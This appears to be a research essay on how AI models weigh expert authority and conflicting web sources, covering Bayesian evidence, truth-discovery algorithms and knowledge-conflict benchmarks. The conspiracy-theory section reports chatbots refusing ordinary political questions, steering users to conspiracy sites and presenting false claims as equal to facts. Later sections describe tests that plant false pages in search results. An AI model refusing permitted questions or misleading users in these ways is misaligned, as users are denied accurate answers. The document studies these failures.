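The WHO's reversal on airborne transmission did follow new evidence, so it deserved more trust than the CDC's.

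The CDC revised its page on vaccines and autism again in July 2026 but still said the claim that vaccines do not cause autism was not evidence-based, according to Funk (2026) in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement*. In August, Brown (2026) reported in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that many paediatricians said they could no longer direct families to the CDC as a trusted source, and that some were writing their own guidance. A parent who asks a chatbot about vaccines and autism may well have seen the CDC's page, so the answer should mention what the agency now claims and explain why the research doesn't support a link.

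There seems to be no published test of whether chatbots changed their answers after the CDC changed its page, but an earlier study gives some reason for concern. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five popular chatbots about vaccines, cancer and three other subjects that attract misinformation. Two experts rated 49.6% of the responses problematic, including 19.6% they rated highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). The questions were deliberately difficult, so the error rate for ordinary health questions may be lower.

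Researchers could easily test this directly by asking a model the same question twice, with search results that differ only in whether they include the old or new CDC page. If the answer changed from "no link" to "unknown", the model would be relying on the agency's name. Researchers could then attribute the same text to an unknown website to measure how much the name affected the answer.

### Conspiracy theories and selective safeguards

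Conspiracy theories test deference because believing one usually requires believing that the official account is false. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) asked seven chatbots about nine such theories in late 2024, as a "casually curious" person would. Five were old, such as the claim that the US government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. The other four concerned recent news, including a claim that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton. The researchers asked between five and 15 questions about each theory. Some were neutral ("What are chemtrails?") and others assumed that the theory was true ("Why are chemtrails so harmful?").

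The chatbots usually identified conspiracy theories as such and countered them with facts. Perplexity did this most consistently and also pointed people to reliable sources. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a stock refusal to 36 questions, mainly about politics. The "Fun Mode" of xAI's Grok-2 Mini often joked about the theories, avoided taking a position and directed people to websites that promoted them. The chatbots countered leading questions slightly more often than neutral ones (78% compared with 73%).

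The responses also varied with the theory. Questions about the assassination of President Kennedy produced far more "bothsidesing", in which a chatbot presents conspiracy claims and verified information as equals. ChatGPT 4 Mini began one answer with the theory that the CIA was involved, before naming Lee Harvey Oswald, the gunman in the official account. It said only later that there was no concrete evidence of CIA involvement. Chatbots often expressed explicit disapproval of racist theories. Even Grok's Fun Mode did not respond with bothsidesing to an antisemitic question about the 2001 attacks.

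FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that companies design their safeguards selectively, with particular attention to racism, national trauma and long-standing political disputes. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the models' answers and could not see how the companies had trained the models. The evidence also differs between theories, and FitzGerald and colleagues acknowledge that some questions about Kennedy's death remain open. The Warren Commission concluded in 1964 that Oswald acted alone, but in 1979 a committee of the House of Representatives found that there had probably been a conspiracy. The committee relied heavily on a sound recording that a scientific panel later rejected. An answer that mentions the committee's conclusion and explains why the evidence for it failed is more informative than one that gives only the Commission's account.

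The age of a theory doesn't fully explain the differences either. The Hurricane Milton claim was days or weeks old, yet chatbots countered it about as firmly as the old theories about the 2001 attacks. They were less effective against the claim that Donald Trump had staged an attempt on his own life in July 2024. A model needs recent reports to assess a shooting, but it can reject the hurricane claim without them because nobody can create a hurricane.

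FitzGerald and colleagues recommend training chatbots to recognize conspiratorial ways of asking questions, whatever the subject, because a list of banned theories goes out of date as news breaks. A model trained this way may reject true claims that sound like conspiracy theories. Perplexity did best in their audit but later dismissed the real capture of Nicolás Maduro as probable misinformation. That was one error in a different version of the product, so it doesn't show that better safeguards caused the mistake, but it does show why a model should search for evidence before correcting someone about a recent event.

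All the products in the audit have since changed, so its rankings are out of date. The question of consistency is still relevant, and a developer can check whether its model treats two claims similarly when the evidence for them is similar and only their political or racial associations differ.

### Should a model that outperforms experts still defer?

Goldman's account gives no special status to human experts. If novices can recognize expertise from a record of correct answers, they can recognize it in a model the same way. A model with a better record than the available experts would be the more credible source.

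A model that is more accurate than the experts would still be wrong in many of its disagreements with them. If a model is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, the experts are right on 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on 14% of questions. The model is right in about 68% of those disagreements. If it had to choose one answer, it should choose its own. But if a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should commit to an answer only when that answer is at least 75% likely to be right, and neither answer is. The model should then give both views, say which it finds more likely, and explain why.

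The model's track record also has to come from the same kind of question as the one being asked. A model that is excellent at diagnosing common diseases may be poor at judging a dispute about a new one. Better reasoning also can't replace missing evidence. A model that reasoned better than every virologist would still lack the laboratory records from Wuhan.

A model can depart from expert opinion more safely in mathematics than in most fields, because others can check its proofs. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra settled nine conjectures that mathematicians had left open, and people can accept the results without trusting the model. A model therefore has no reason to defer to experts who think a conjecture is too hard to settle. A judgement that experts have misread 30 medical studies is harder to verify, so a model should be more reluctant to present it as settled.

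A model's agreement with experts may add little evidence that they are right, because the model learned much of what it knows from their writing and may have learned their mistakes too. If experts also begin to rely on the model, their agreement with it becomes weaker evidence as well. A developer could reduce this problem by asking experts to record their own judgement before they see the model's.

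A non-specialist can make some useful checks when a model contradicts the experts. They can open the studies the model cites and see whether the conclusions match its description. They can ask it for the experts' best reply, then look for that reply in the experts' own words, since the model may present a weak version. They can also ask for a prediction based on the model's claim, such as the result of a trial due next month, and compare it with the outcome.

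To judge the model's general record, people should look for tests run by someone other than its developer. A company that sells a model profits if customers believe it is better than the experts, which by Goldman's standards is a reason to discount the company's own account.

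## How can a fact be established without an authority?

Several weak sources can sometimes establish a fact that none could settle alone. Suppose three local news sites report that a small town's mayor has resigned, and nobody at the town hall will comment. Because there was already talk of a scandal, a careful reader might have put the chance of a resignation at 20% before seeing the reports. The reports should raise that estimate, but how much depends on how reliable the sites are and whether each found out independently.

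### Combining reports

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a claim T after a report R:

P(T | R) = P(R | T) × P(T) / P(R)

P(R | T) is the probability that the site would publish the report if the claim were true. An equation of the same form gives the probability that the claim is false. Dividing one by the other removes P(R), which is hard to estimate, and leaves

new odds = old odds × P(R | T) / P(R | not T)

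Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose each site would report the resignation with probability 0.7 if it had happened and 0.3 if it had not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, so one report raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.58, a probability of about 37%.

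If the sites are independent, each additional report multiplies the odds by 2.33. But if the other two sites copy whatever the first one publishes, they would carry the story whether or not it was true, so their reports have a likelihood ratio of 1 and don't change the odds.

A reader often can't tell whether a site copied its story. If each later site has a 50% chance of having copied the first, it repeats the story with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 if the mayor has resigned, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 if she has not. Each later report then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.31.

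| Reports | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the mayor resigned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20% |
| One report, or three copies of it | 2.33 | 37% |
| Three, with an even chance that each later one is a copy | 3.99 | 50% |
| Three independent reports | 12.7 | 76% |

With a confidence threshold of 75%, a model could say that the mayor has resigned after three independent reports, but not after three copies of the same report. Five independent reports would raise the probability to about 95%. If there were an even chance of copying, it would take 14 reports to reach that level.

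One well-placed source can be stronger evidence than several ordinary ones. If the town clerk would confirm a real resignation with probability 0.95 and a false one with probability 0.05, the clerk's confirmation alone raises the probability from 20% to 83%. A source's silence can also be evidence. If a fourth independent site would normally have covered the story but has published nothing, its silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.7 and lowers the 76% to 58%. This adjustment is valid only if the search hasn't missed a story the site did publish.

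The weak point of the calculation is the 0.3, because readers seldom know how often a site publishes false stories. Three independent reports make the resignation 99% likely if the true figure is 0.1, but only 41% likely if it is 0.5. Reporting "76%" to a user would therefore imply too much precision, but a model could still report with some confidence that three copies of the same story are no better evidence than one.

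### When a majority is right

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about when to trust a majority. Suppose an odd number of voters, M, choose between two answers. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are unrelated. The probability that the majority is right is

Σ C(M, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ᵏ

where k runs over every whole number above M/2, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of M. For three news sites that are each right 70% of the time, this is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78%. For 11 sites it is 92%, and it approaches certainty as the number grows. If p is below 50%, the majority gets worse as it grows.

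Condorcet's formula gives the success rate of majorities over many questions, but a particular majority may be much less reliable. Suppose two of the three sites report that the mayor has resigned and the third reports that she is still in office. The third report cancels one of the others, and the remaining report isn't enough to outweigh how unlikely a resignation was to begin with. The probability that she has resigned is 37%, so the majority is probably wrong.

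The assumption that errors are unrelated is the more serious problem. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that it holds only if nothing but the truth links the votes. Jurors in a trial all see the same evidence, so if it is misleading, it misleads them together. The same would happen to the news sites if they had all read the same forged resignation letter. If there is a 15% chance that the letter is forged, adding more sites that rely on it cannot raise their chance of being right above about 85%.

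*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives a formula for the damage. It assumes that each voter's error depends partly on a factor that all voters share and partly on private chance. With unlimited voters, the majority is wrong with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p) / √ρ)

where ρ is the fraction of the variation that comes from the shared factor, and Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If p is 70% and ρ is one half, the majority is wrong 23% of the time. An unlimited number of such voters would therefore be right 77% of the time, which is slightly worse than three independent ones.

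*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) describes a fundamental tension between voters' competence and their independence. For example, the reporters who know most about a town hall may all have the same contact inside it, so a model that uses only the best-informed sites may end up with fewer independent sources than it started with.

### Estimating reliability and truth together

So far the reliability of each site has been a given, but in practice a program may face hundreds of unfamiliar sources and have no record for any of them. Truth-discovery algorithms assume that a source is reliable if its claims are true, and that a claim is probably true if reliable sources make it. This is circular, so the algorithms begin with a guess and repeat the calculation until the results settle.

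Yin, Han and Yu published TruthFinder, one of the earliest such methods, in 2008. It estimates a source's reliability as the average probability of its claims, and a claim's probability as the chance that at least one of its sources is right. If three sites that are each 70% reliable make the same claim, that chance is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%, whereas Bayes' rule gives 76%. TruthFinder reduces such figures with a "dampening factor", but the factor is the same whether or not the sources copied each other.

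Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, tried to work out which sources had copied from others, using shared mistakes as the main clue. Two independent sources will often both give the right answer, because there is only one, but they will rarely choose the same wrong answer out of many.

Bayes' rule applies here too, with copying as the claim. In one experiment, Dong and colleagues assumed that sources are wrong 20% of the time, that each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and that a copier copies 80% of its entries. Under these assumptions, a shared right answer multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2, while a shared wrong answer multiplies them by about 400. If the initial chance of copying is 20%, one shared mistake raises it to 99%. Each question the two sources answer differently divides the odds by five.

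A shared mistake is much weaker evidence of copying when the question is yes-or-no. There is only one possible wrong answer, so the same formula gives a ratio of about 4. Two sites that wrongly say the mayor has resigned may both have misread the situation, but if they give the same wrong birth date for her, one probably copied the other.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the method with five databases that list the employers of five computer scientists. Database A is right about everyone. D and E copied from C and added new errors.

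| Researcher | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | U. of Washington | U. of Washington | U. of Washington |

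A simple majority vote gets DeWitt, Carey and Halevy wrong, because C and its copies outvote A and B. TruthFinder also accepts everything in C. The algorithm of Dong and colleagues proceeds as follows:

1. Give every database the same starting accuracy, here 80%.
2. For each pair, calculate the probability that one copied from the other.
3. For each researcher, add up the support for each employer. An accurate database adds more, and one that probably copied adds less.
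4. Set each database's accuracy to the average probability that its entries are true.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the accuracies no longer change.

After one round, the algorithm still favoured BEA for Carey, with a score of 2.0 against 1.61 for UC Irvine, and it rated A slightly below C. But Google had narrowly overtaken the University of Washington for Halevy. That counted in A's favour and against C, so A's entries carried more weight in the next round. In the fourth round UC Irvine overtook BEA, and all the algorithm's choices were right. The algorithm finally put A's accuracy at 97% and C's at 40%, close to the true values of 100% and 40%.

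Dong and colleagues also tested their algorithm on real data, the authors that 877 online bookshops listed for 1,263 computing books. They compared the results for 100 books with the names on the covers. A majority vote was right for 71, TruthFinder for 83, and their algorithm for 87, or 89 in a version that also gave partial credit for similar author lists. A majority vote among only the ten shops that others had probably copied most was right for 58% of the books. An AI model that treats a page as reliable because many other sites repeat it could therefore trust a poor source.

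### How the loop fails

The loop can't detect a shared mistake unless it has first identified the truth. Suppose it had processed ten news sites an hour after the explosion in Viacha. Nine repeat the defence ministry's statement that nobody was injured, and the tenth, a local radio station's, reports casualties. If the loop starts by weighting all ten equally, it accepts "nobody injured". It then rates the nine sites as more reliable than the radio station, so "nobody injured" wins by more in the next round. It also stops counting the agreement among the nine as a sign of a shared mistake, because it has classified their claim as true. The loop ends with more confidence in the wrong answer than it had at the start.

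Dong and colleagues therefore check for copying from the first round, but this isn't always enough. In one simulation, ten independent sources were each wrong 90% of the time and nine others copied one of them. The independent sources seldom agreed with each other, so the copied answers still had slightly more support after the algorithm detected the copying. The copiers' estimated accuracy then rose until their answers dominated the results. Ignoring copying altogether was worse. In a different simulation, algorithms that estimated accuracy without detecting copying did worse than a simple majority vote.

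Someone who understands the method can also defeat it. Dong and colleagues added liars to a simulated group of 25 sources and counted how many it took to establish one falsehood. Even 1,000 crude liars, which copied everything from a single bad source, failed. But four were enough if their original source was right about everything else and they copied only 80% of its entries. Networks of copied propaganda sites could use the same tactic, publishing mostly accurate news to earn trust. Establishing five falsehoods at once took more than 700 of these careful liars, so the method still limits how much they can lie about.

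*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that copying from a good source is harder to detect because it leaves few shared mistakes. This copying does less harm while the source is right, but when the source makes a rare mistake, the copies look like independent confirmation. One remedy the survey mentions is to use outside information about who copies whom. On Twitter, researchers have used records of who follows and reposts whom. For news, an agency credit at the top of an article serves the same purpose and is much simpler than any statistical test.

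The date of a report can matter as much as its source. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, cite the "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines as a false story that spread across several sources. It began in 2008, when a six-year-old article about the airline's real bankruptcy resurfaced as if it were new. Tracing the story to its origin would have revealed an accurate but old report, while counting the sites that carried it would only have made the story seem more credible.

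### Methods that people use

Intelligence services have long graded sources and information separately. In the system NATO countries use, a source gets a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if nobody can judge its reliability. The information gets a number from 1 (confirmed) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if nobody can judge its truth. A convincing scan of the mayor's resignation letter on a gossip site with a poor record might get D2. A barely plausible report in a respected newspaper might get B4.

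Keeping the grades apart stops an analyst from believing everything a good source reports or ignoring everything from a bad one. It also separates two quantities in the Bayesian calculation. The letter is a rough guide to the likelihood ratio, while the number depends partly on the prior and on other reports. But neither grade translates into a definite probability. Irwin and Mandel, in *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production* (2019), argued that such scales hide how subjective the judgements are, and recommended that analysts give a numerical probability that the information is accurate. A model that graded pages this way would also need to convert its grades into probabilities before it could combine them.

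Journalists rely more on corroboration. The Associated Press normally requires more than one source when its sources are anonymous, and its reporters should hold a story while they look for another. It makes rare exceptions when an authoritative source gives so much detail that the accuracy isn't in doubt. Both parts of the rule make sense because a second independent source or a single very good one can greatly raise the odds that a story is true. The rule gives little protection if both sources learned the story from the same person. Reporters can reduce that risk by asking each source how they know.

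Professional fact-checkers judge an unfamiliar website mainly by looking at what other sources say about it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University observed ten fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 undergraduates as they assessed websites. The historians and students often stayed on the page, where a professional logo or an official-sounding name could mislead them. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to look up the organization behind the site. Wineburg and McGrew call this "lateral reading". It works because a site's owners control its content but not what others publish about them, unless they also control the other sites.

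A language model with web search can carry out many of these steps, often faster than a person. It can read laterally, look for an agency credit, compare the wording of articles to find copies, and sort reports by date to find the earliest one. It can also calculate the probability under different assumptions about copying. But the fact that a model can do these things is poor evidence that a product does them unprompted when retrieved pages conflict.

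Other steps are harder for a chatbot, which normally can't phone the town hall or ask a witness how she knows. It can't tell that anonymous officials quoted in two articles attended the same briefing if neither article mentions it. Dong and colleagues' test for copying requires many facts covered by the same sources, but a model answering one question has usually read only a few pages about one event.

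A model should also be careful about counting its memory as a source. If a claim it learned in training also appears on a web page, the model may have learned it from that page or a copy. It has no reliable way to tell, so the agreement should usually add little to its confidence.

### Asking several models

Someone who doubts one chatbot's answer can ask two more. If all three search the web and find the same article about the mayor, their agreement adds no evidence beyond that article, so the probability stays at 37%. Models also often share errors when they answer from memory.

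Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They also examined a larger set of 349 models, mostly on questions with ten options. In that set, models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A user who consulted both might have mistaken a shared error for independent confirmation.

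The overlap in models' errors also matters when one model grades others. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as an answer key for the rest. This made less accurate models look better than they were, because the key marked a wrong answer as correct whenever both models made the same mistake. A developer who uses one model to check another's facts would likewise miss the errors they share.

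Language models can all agree on a wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If the models had chosen among the wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from 23% to 100%, and on some questions all 37 chose the same wrong answer. On a few of these questions, the answer key could be mistaken and the models right.

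Newer measurements support the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting couldn't identify which one. Comparing the vote with the best model is a little unfair to voting, since nobody knows which model is best until someone has marked the answers. On an unsettled question, a user might still do better with the majority than with a model picked at random.

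Adding more models soon stops helping. Under the formula for correlated forecasters, any number of models is worth at most 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between the models' errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes such a limit for models that judge other models' work. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges were worth about two independent ones, and that the best judge did better alone than the whole panel. Under the formula, nine judges are worth two if ρ is about 0.44, and at that correlation an unlimited number would be worth only 2.3.

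Correlated votes can still be useful. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three programs built on the same model to identify which speakers at council meetings were members of the public. The programs gave the model different kinds of input, and between 24% and 30% of each program's errors were unique to it. A majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any of the three alone. This is one narrow task, but it suggests that showing one model different evidence can help more than showing several models the same evidence.

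Comparing the models' reasons may also be more useful than counting their answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes checking the reasoning behind competing answers, because correlated models can agree on the same wrong answer. If three chatbots say that the mayor resigned, the user learns more by asking each for its earliest source. If all three link to the same article, there is only one report, but if one links to the council's minutes, the other two answers hardly matter.

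### Checking the fact itself

Relying on the council's minutes still means trusting whoever wrote them. For some questions, people can test an answer directly without trusting whoever proposed it. A cryptographic mystery that had lasted more than 25 years ended this way in October 2026.

In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use to create and check digital signatures. Each curve came from a "seed", a string of 160 bits that a standard procedure turned into part of the curve's equation. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds and didn't explain where they came from, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Some people suspected that the NSA had chosen seeds that produced weak curves it could secretly break. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) notes that they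 had some reason to suspect this, because the agency had put a backdoor in a different standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

According to the best available testimony, Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, made the seeds by scrambling an English sentence. In the account Anthropic quotes, the sentence was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas's colleague Bob Reiter had written the code but no longer remembered the details. Solinas died in early 2023. Later that year, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a $12,288 reward to anyone who could recover the sentences (Valsorda, *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*).

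The NIST elliptic curve seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that the NSA had started from the computer's clock. An internal version of Claude found this in less than half an hour, after an Anthropic employee gave it the problem without mentioning the mistaken theory that the seeds came from a sentence, according to Faridi (2026) in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*.

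In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes checking this with his own program, which sets the generator to a particular second, draws 20 bytes at a time, and tries each batch as a seed. With the generator set to 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd batch matched the published seed for P-256, the most widely used curve. The seeds for the other curves matched at other times in 1997 and 1998.

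The match is overwhelming evidence. By Valsorda's generous estimate, the method could have produced about 2³⁰ seeds in those two years, out of 2¹⁶⁰ possible strings. A seed made another way would therefore match by chance about once in 2¹³⁰ attempts. This gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 2¹³⁰, compared with 2.33 for each news report about the mayor. Even a reader who thought Claude was almost always wrong would have to accept the result.

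Valsorda calculates that the clock method would have left the NSA barely 30 bits of freedom in choosing the seed, which makes any deliberate backdoor implausible. The technique for choosing a weak curve that the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described in 2017 required about 70 bits, so the NSA could not have used it. However, the clock method yields about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and Valsorda found no rule that accounts for the ones the NSA left out.

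Solinas met most of the usual tests of a good source. He had worked on the curves, he was an expert in the subject, and nobody needed to doubt his honesty. But the story was wrong, and human searchers had looked for sentences because of it. Weighing testimony could not have corrected it, because every version came from the same few people's memories.

People can establish a fact without an authority when they can test a proposed answer using evidence they can obtain themselves. This works for mathematical proofs and for many claims about software, since anyone can run the program. A reader can look up a quotation in the original document or add up a published table to check the total. Investigators can often establish where a photograph was taken by matching its buildings and hills with satellite images. These questions are well suited to AI models that can propose many candidate answers,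 because checking an answer is easy even when finding it is very hard.

Scientific experiments can also be checked by repeating them, but this can take months and the result may vary by chance. Private motives and unrecorded conversations usually leave nothing to test. Checking also requires access, and outsiders can't examine the Wuhan laboratories' records, for example.

People who can't read Valsorda's code still have to trust someone else about the result. But they no longer depend on the NSA or Anthropic, because any programmer could repeat the calculation and would have good reason to publicize a failure. In Viacha, the genetic tests on the last six victims also checked the facts directly, which no model could have done from a web search.

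## What do models do when their sources conflict?

A model that searches the web often finds pages that contradict each other or what it learned in training. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that searches returned contradictory evidence for 25% of questions, even when the questions were unambiguous. A person could handle such a conflict by checking whether some sources copied others and how reliable each has been, but models often use cruder methods.

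### Five kinds of disagreement

*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the right response depends on why the sources disagree. Its dataset contains 458 questions with about nine Google results each, and expert annotators sorted the questions into five types.

| Type | Example | Response it calls for | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? ("10 April 1912" and "April 1912") | Answer directly, without hedging | 161 |
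| Complementary answers | Who has the biggest airport? (by area or by passengers) | Combine the answers without presenting them as a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Describe the disagreement and summarize each view neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? (35, 37 or 38) | Prefer the newest figure | 62 |
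| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? (one page gives the date of the last episode) | Ignore the false page | 5 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the type of conflict correctly 65.3% of the time, the best result among five models. Answering "no conflict" every time would have scored 35%.

When models simply answered the questions, they gave the appropriate type of response between 59% and 68% of the time. Most of their other responses were not false. On questions with a single right answer, about 90% of responses included that answer, but many presented it badly. For example, when asked how many people had visited the International Space Station, one model reported 258 and "over 260" as if two sources disagreed, when one figure was older.

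Conflicting opinions caused the most trouble. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with extra reasoning, responded properly to only 36% of questions with this type of conflict, compared with 74% to 83% for the other types. It usually failed by giving only one view or strongly favouring one. When Cattan and colleagues told the model which type of conflict it faced, the figure rose to 88%, so the model could describe a debate but often didn't identify when to do so. Across all the models and conflict types, supplying the correct type raised the rate of proper responses by an average of 24 percentage points. Having a model predict the type first raised it by nine.

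Two of the prescribed responses are questionable for unsettled facts. The category of conflicting opinions includes philosophical questions, such as whether humans are fundamentally good, and research questions on which the evidence may be lopsided. A neutral summary of both sides on vaccines and autism would score well on this test but still be false balance. The rule for outdated information is questionable because the newest figure may be provisional, like the early death tolls from Viacha.

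### Can a small model recognize the type?

Sorting every search by type adds cost and delay, so Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, tried a cheaper tool called a "decision model". It reads the search results and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of options, rather than writing text. On 406 of the same questions, 11 decision models were right 50% to 67% of the time, compared with 61% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 70% for the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash.

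The decision models cost at most $0.41 per thousand questions, compared with $3.65 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Khatri and colleagues also sent Gemini the quarter of questions on which each decision model was least confident. Eight of the 11 combinations did about as well as Gemini alone, at 25% to 37% of its cost. Small models can therefore handle most of these questions, but even the best system in the comparison misclassified three in ten.

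False pages were harder to catch. The original collection had only five cases of misinformation, so Khatri and colleagues made 96 more. For each, they took a question on which the sources agreed and rewrote one page to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified misinformation in 52% of these cases. The decision models did so in 7% to 67%, and the two that caught the most also raised false alarms on about a fifth of the unaltered sets.

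It is unclear whether predicting the type of conflict improves the final answer. Khatri and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write answers with and without a predicted type, and used two models to judge them. Gemini's own predictions raised the share of proper responses from 87.9% to 91.6% in one judge's ratings but brought no gain in the other's. Providing the correct type improved both judges' ratings, so classification errors probably cancel much of the benefit.

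### Does the answer admit the conflict?

Most automatic fact-checking methods count a claim as supported if any retrieved page supports it, even if another page contradicts it. ConflictScore, the method of Liu and colleagues, looks for both. It works in three steps:

1. A language model splits an answer into separate factual claims.
2. It compares each claim with each page and labels the page as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant.
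3. A program calculates the share of claims that have at least one page on each side.

If four of an answer's six claims have both supporting and contradicting pages, the score is 0.67. A second version measures how strong the opposition is. For each claim, it divides the number of contradicting pages by the number that either support or contradict it, then averages the results. A claim with three pages for it and one against contributes 0.25. Lower scores are better in both versions.

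Suppose a chatbot says that everyone should get vaccinated. Two pages support this, and two others contradict it by listing exceptions, such as severe allergies. The chatbot would score better if it said that most people should get vaccinated but that some have medical reasons not to. Liu and colleagues count a page as support if it supports part of a claim, so all four pages would support this answer.

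Asking models to be balanced made little difference. Three models each wrote 100 short reports from conflicting pages, and between 51% and 54% of their claims were supported by some pages and contradicted by others. Asking the models to hedge and consider all perspectives reduced this to between 50% and 52%. More detailed instructions raised it to 56% for one model, Qwen3-32B. Liu and colleagues suspect that the detailed instructions led models to write "A reports X; B reports Y", which the method counts as two one-sided claims. If so, the score penalizes a style that can be useful to readers.

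Showing a model the specific conflicts worked better. Liu and colleagues had models answer two-option questions about common misconceptions using ten web pages per question, then showed each model the conflicts in its evidence and asked it to answer again. On questions with a detected conflict, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed five of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4.1 mini corrected 16 of 43 wrong answers and changed eight of 207 right ones. Over the whole test, Gemini's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 84.2% to 85.2%. Some of the gain may come from the second attempt itself, which the comparison prompts didn't allow.

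In one case, a model correctly answered that only importing and selling chewing gum are illegal in Singapore. After reviewing the conflict, it changed its answer to say that chewing gum is illegal, because several seemingly authoritative pages contained that claim. ConflictScore gives every page equal weight, so it can prompt a model to review its answer but can't identify which pages are reliable.

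### Why a fixed rule fails

A developer could settle such conflicts in advance with a rule, such as always trusting the page or always trusting what the model learned in training. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, prove that no such rule can be best everywhere. They score a right answer as 1, a wrong answer as -1, and abstaining as 0.

A hypothetical model's memory is right on 60% of questions, whether or not the page it retrieves is right. If r is the share of pages that are right, the rule "trust the page" scores an average of r − (1 − r), or 2r − 1, points per question. "Trust memory" scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, whatever r is. Answering only when the two agree scores 0.6r, if the page and the model never make the same mistake. The table shows the points per 100 questions.

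| Rule | 20% of pages right | 50% right | 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the page | −60 | 0 | 80 |
| Trust memory | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Answer only if they agree | 12 | 30 | 54 |

Each rule wins in one column. In general, a fixed rule has one average score on right pages, S(1), and another on wrong pages, S(0). Its overall score is

S(r) = r × S(1) + (1 − r) × S(0)

which is a straight line in r. The best attainable score at each r is the highest of all these lines. The maximum of several straight lines is convex, meaning that it bends upwards, so no line can rise above it. A rule matches the best score only where that rule is itself the best choice, and loses points everywhere else. A developer who knew r could switch rules as it changed.

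The proof assumes that settings differ only in their share of correct pages. If the wrong pages in a new setting are also harder to recognize, a rule's score on them changes and its line moves.

A method called AdaCAD compares a model's predictions with and without the retrieved page, and gives the page more weight the more the predictions differ. A large difference is good evidence that the model and the page conflict, but it isn't evidence of which one is right. If a model strongly predicts that something happened in 1912 and the page gives 1915, the difference is the same whichever year is correct.

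Pham and Tran tested this on GRACE, a benchmark they built from questions about linked facts in the database Wikidata. Each question comes in four versions, in which the supplied facts are correct, missing a link, wrong, or a mixture of correct and wrong. Only the supplied facts change, so any difference in the score comes from them. None of the 13 existing methods did well both when the facts were correct and when they were wrong.

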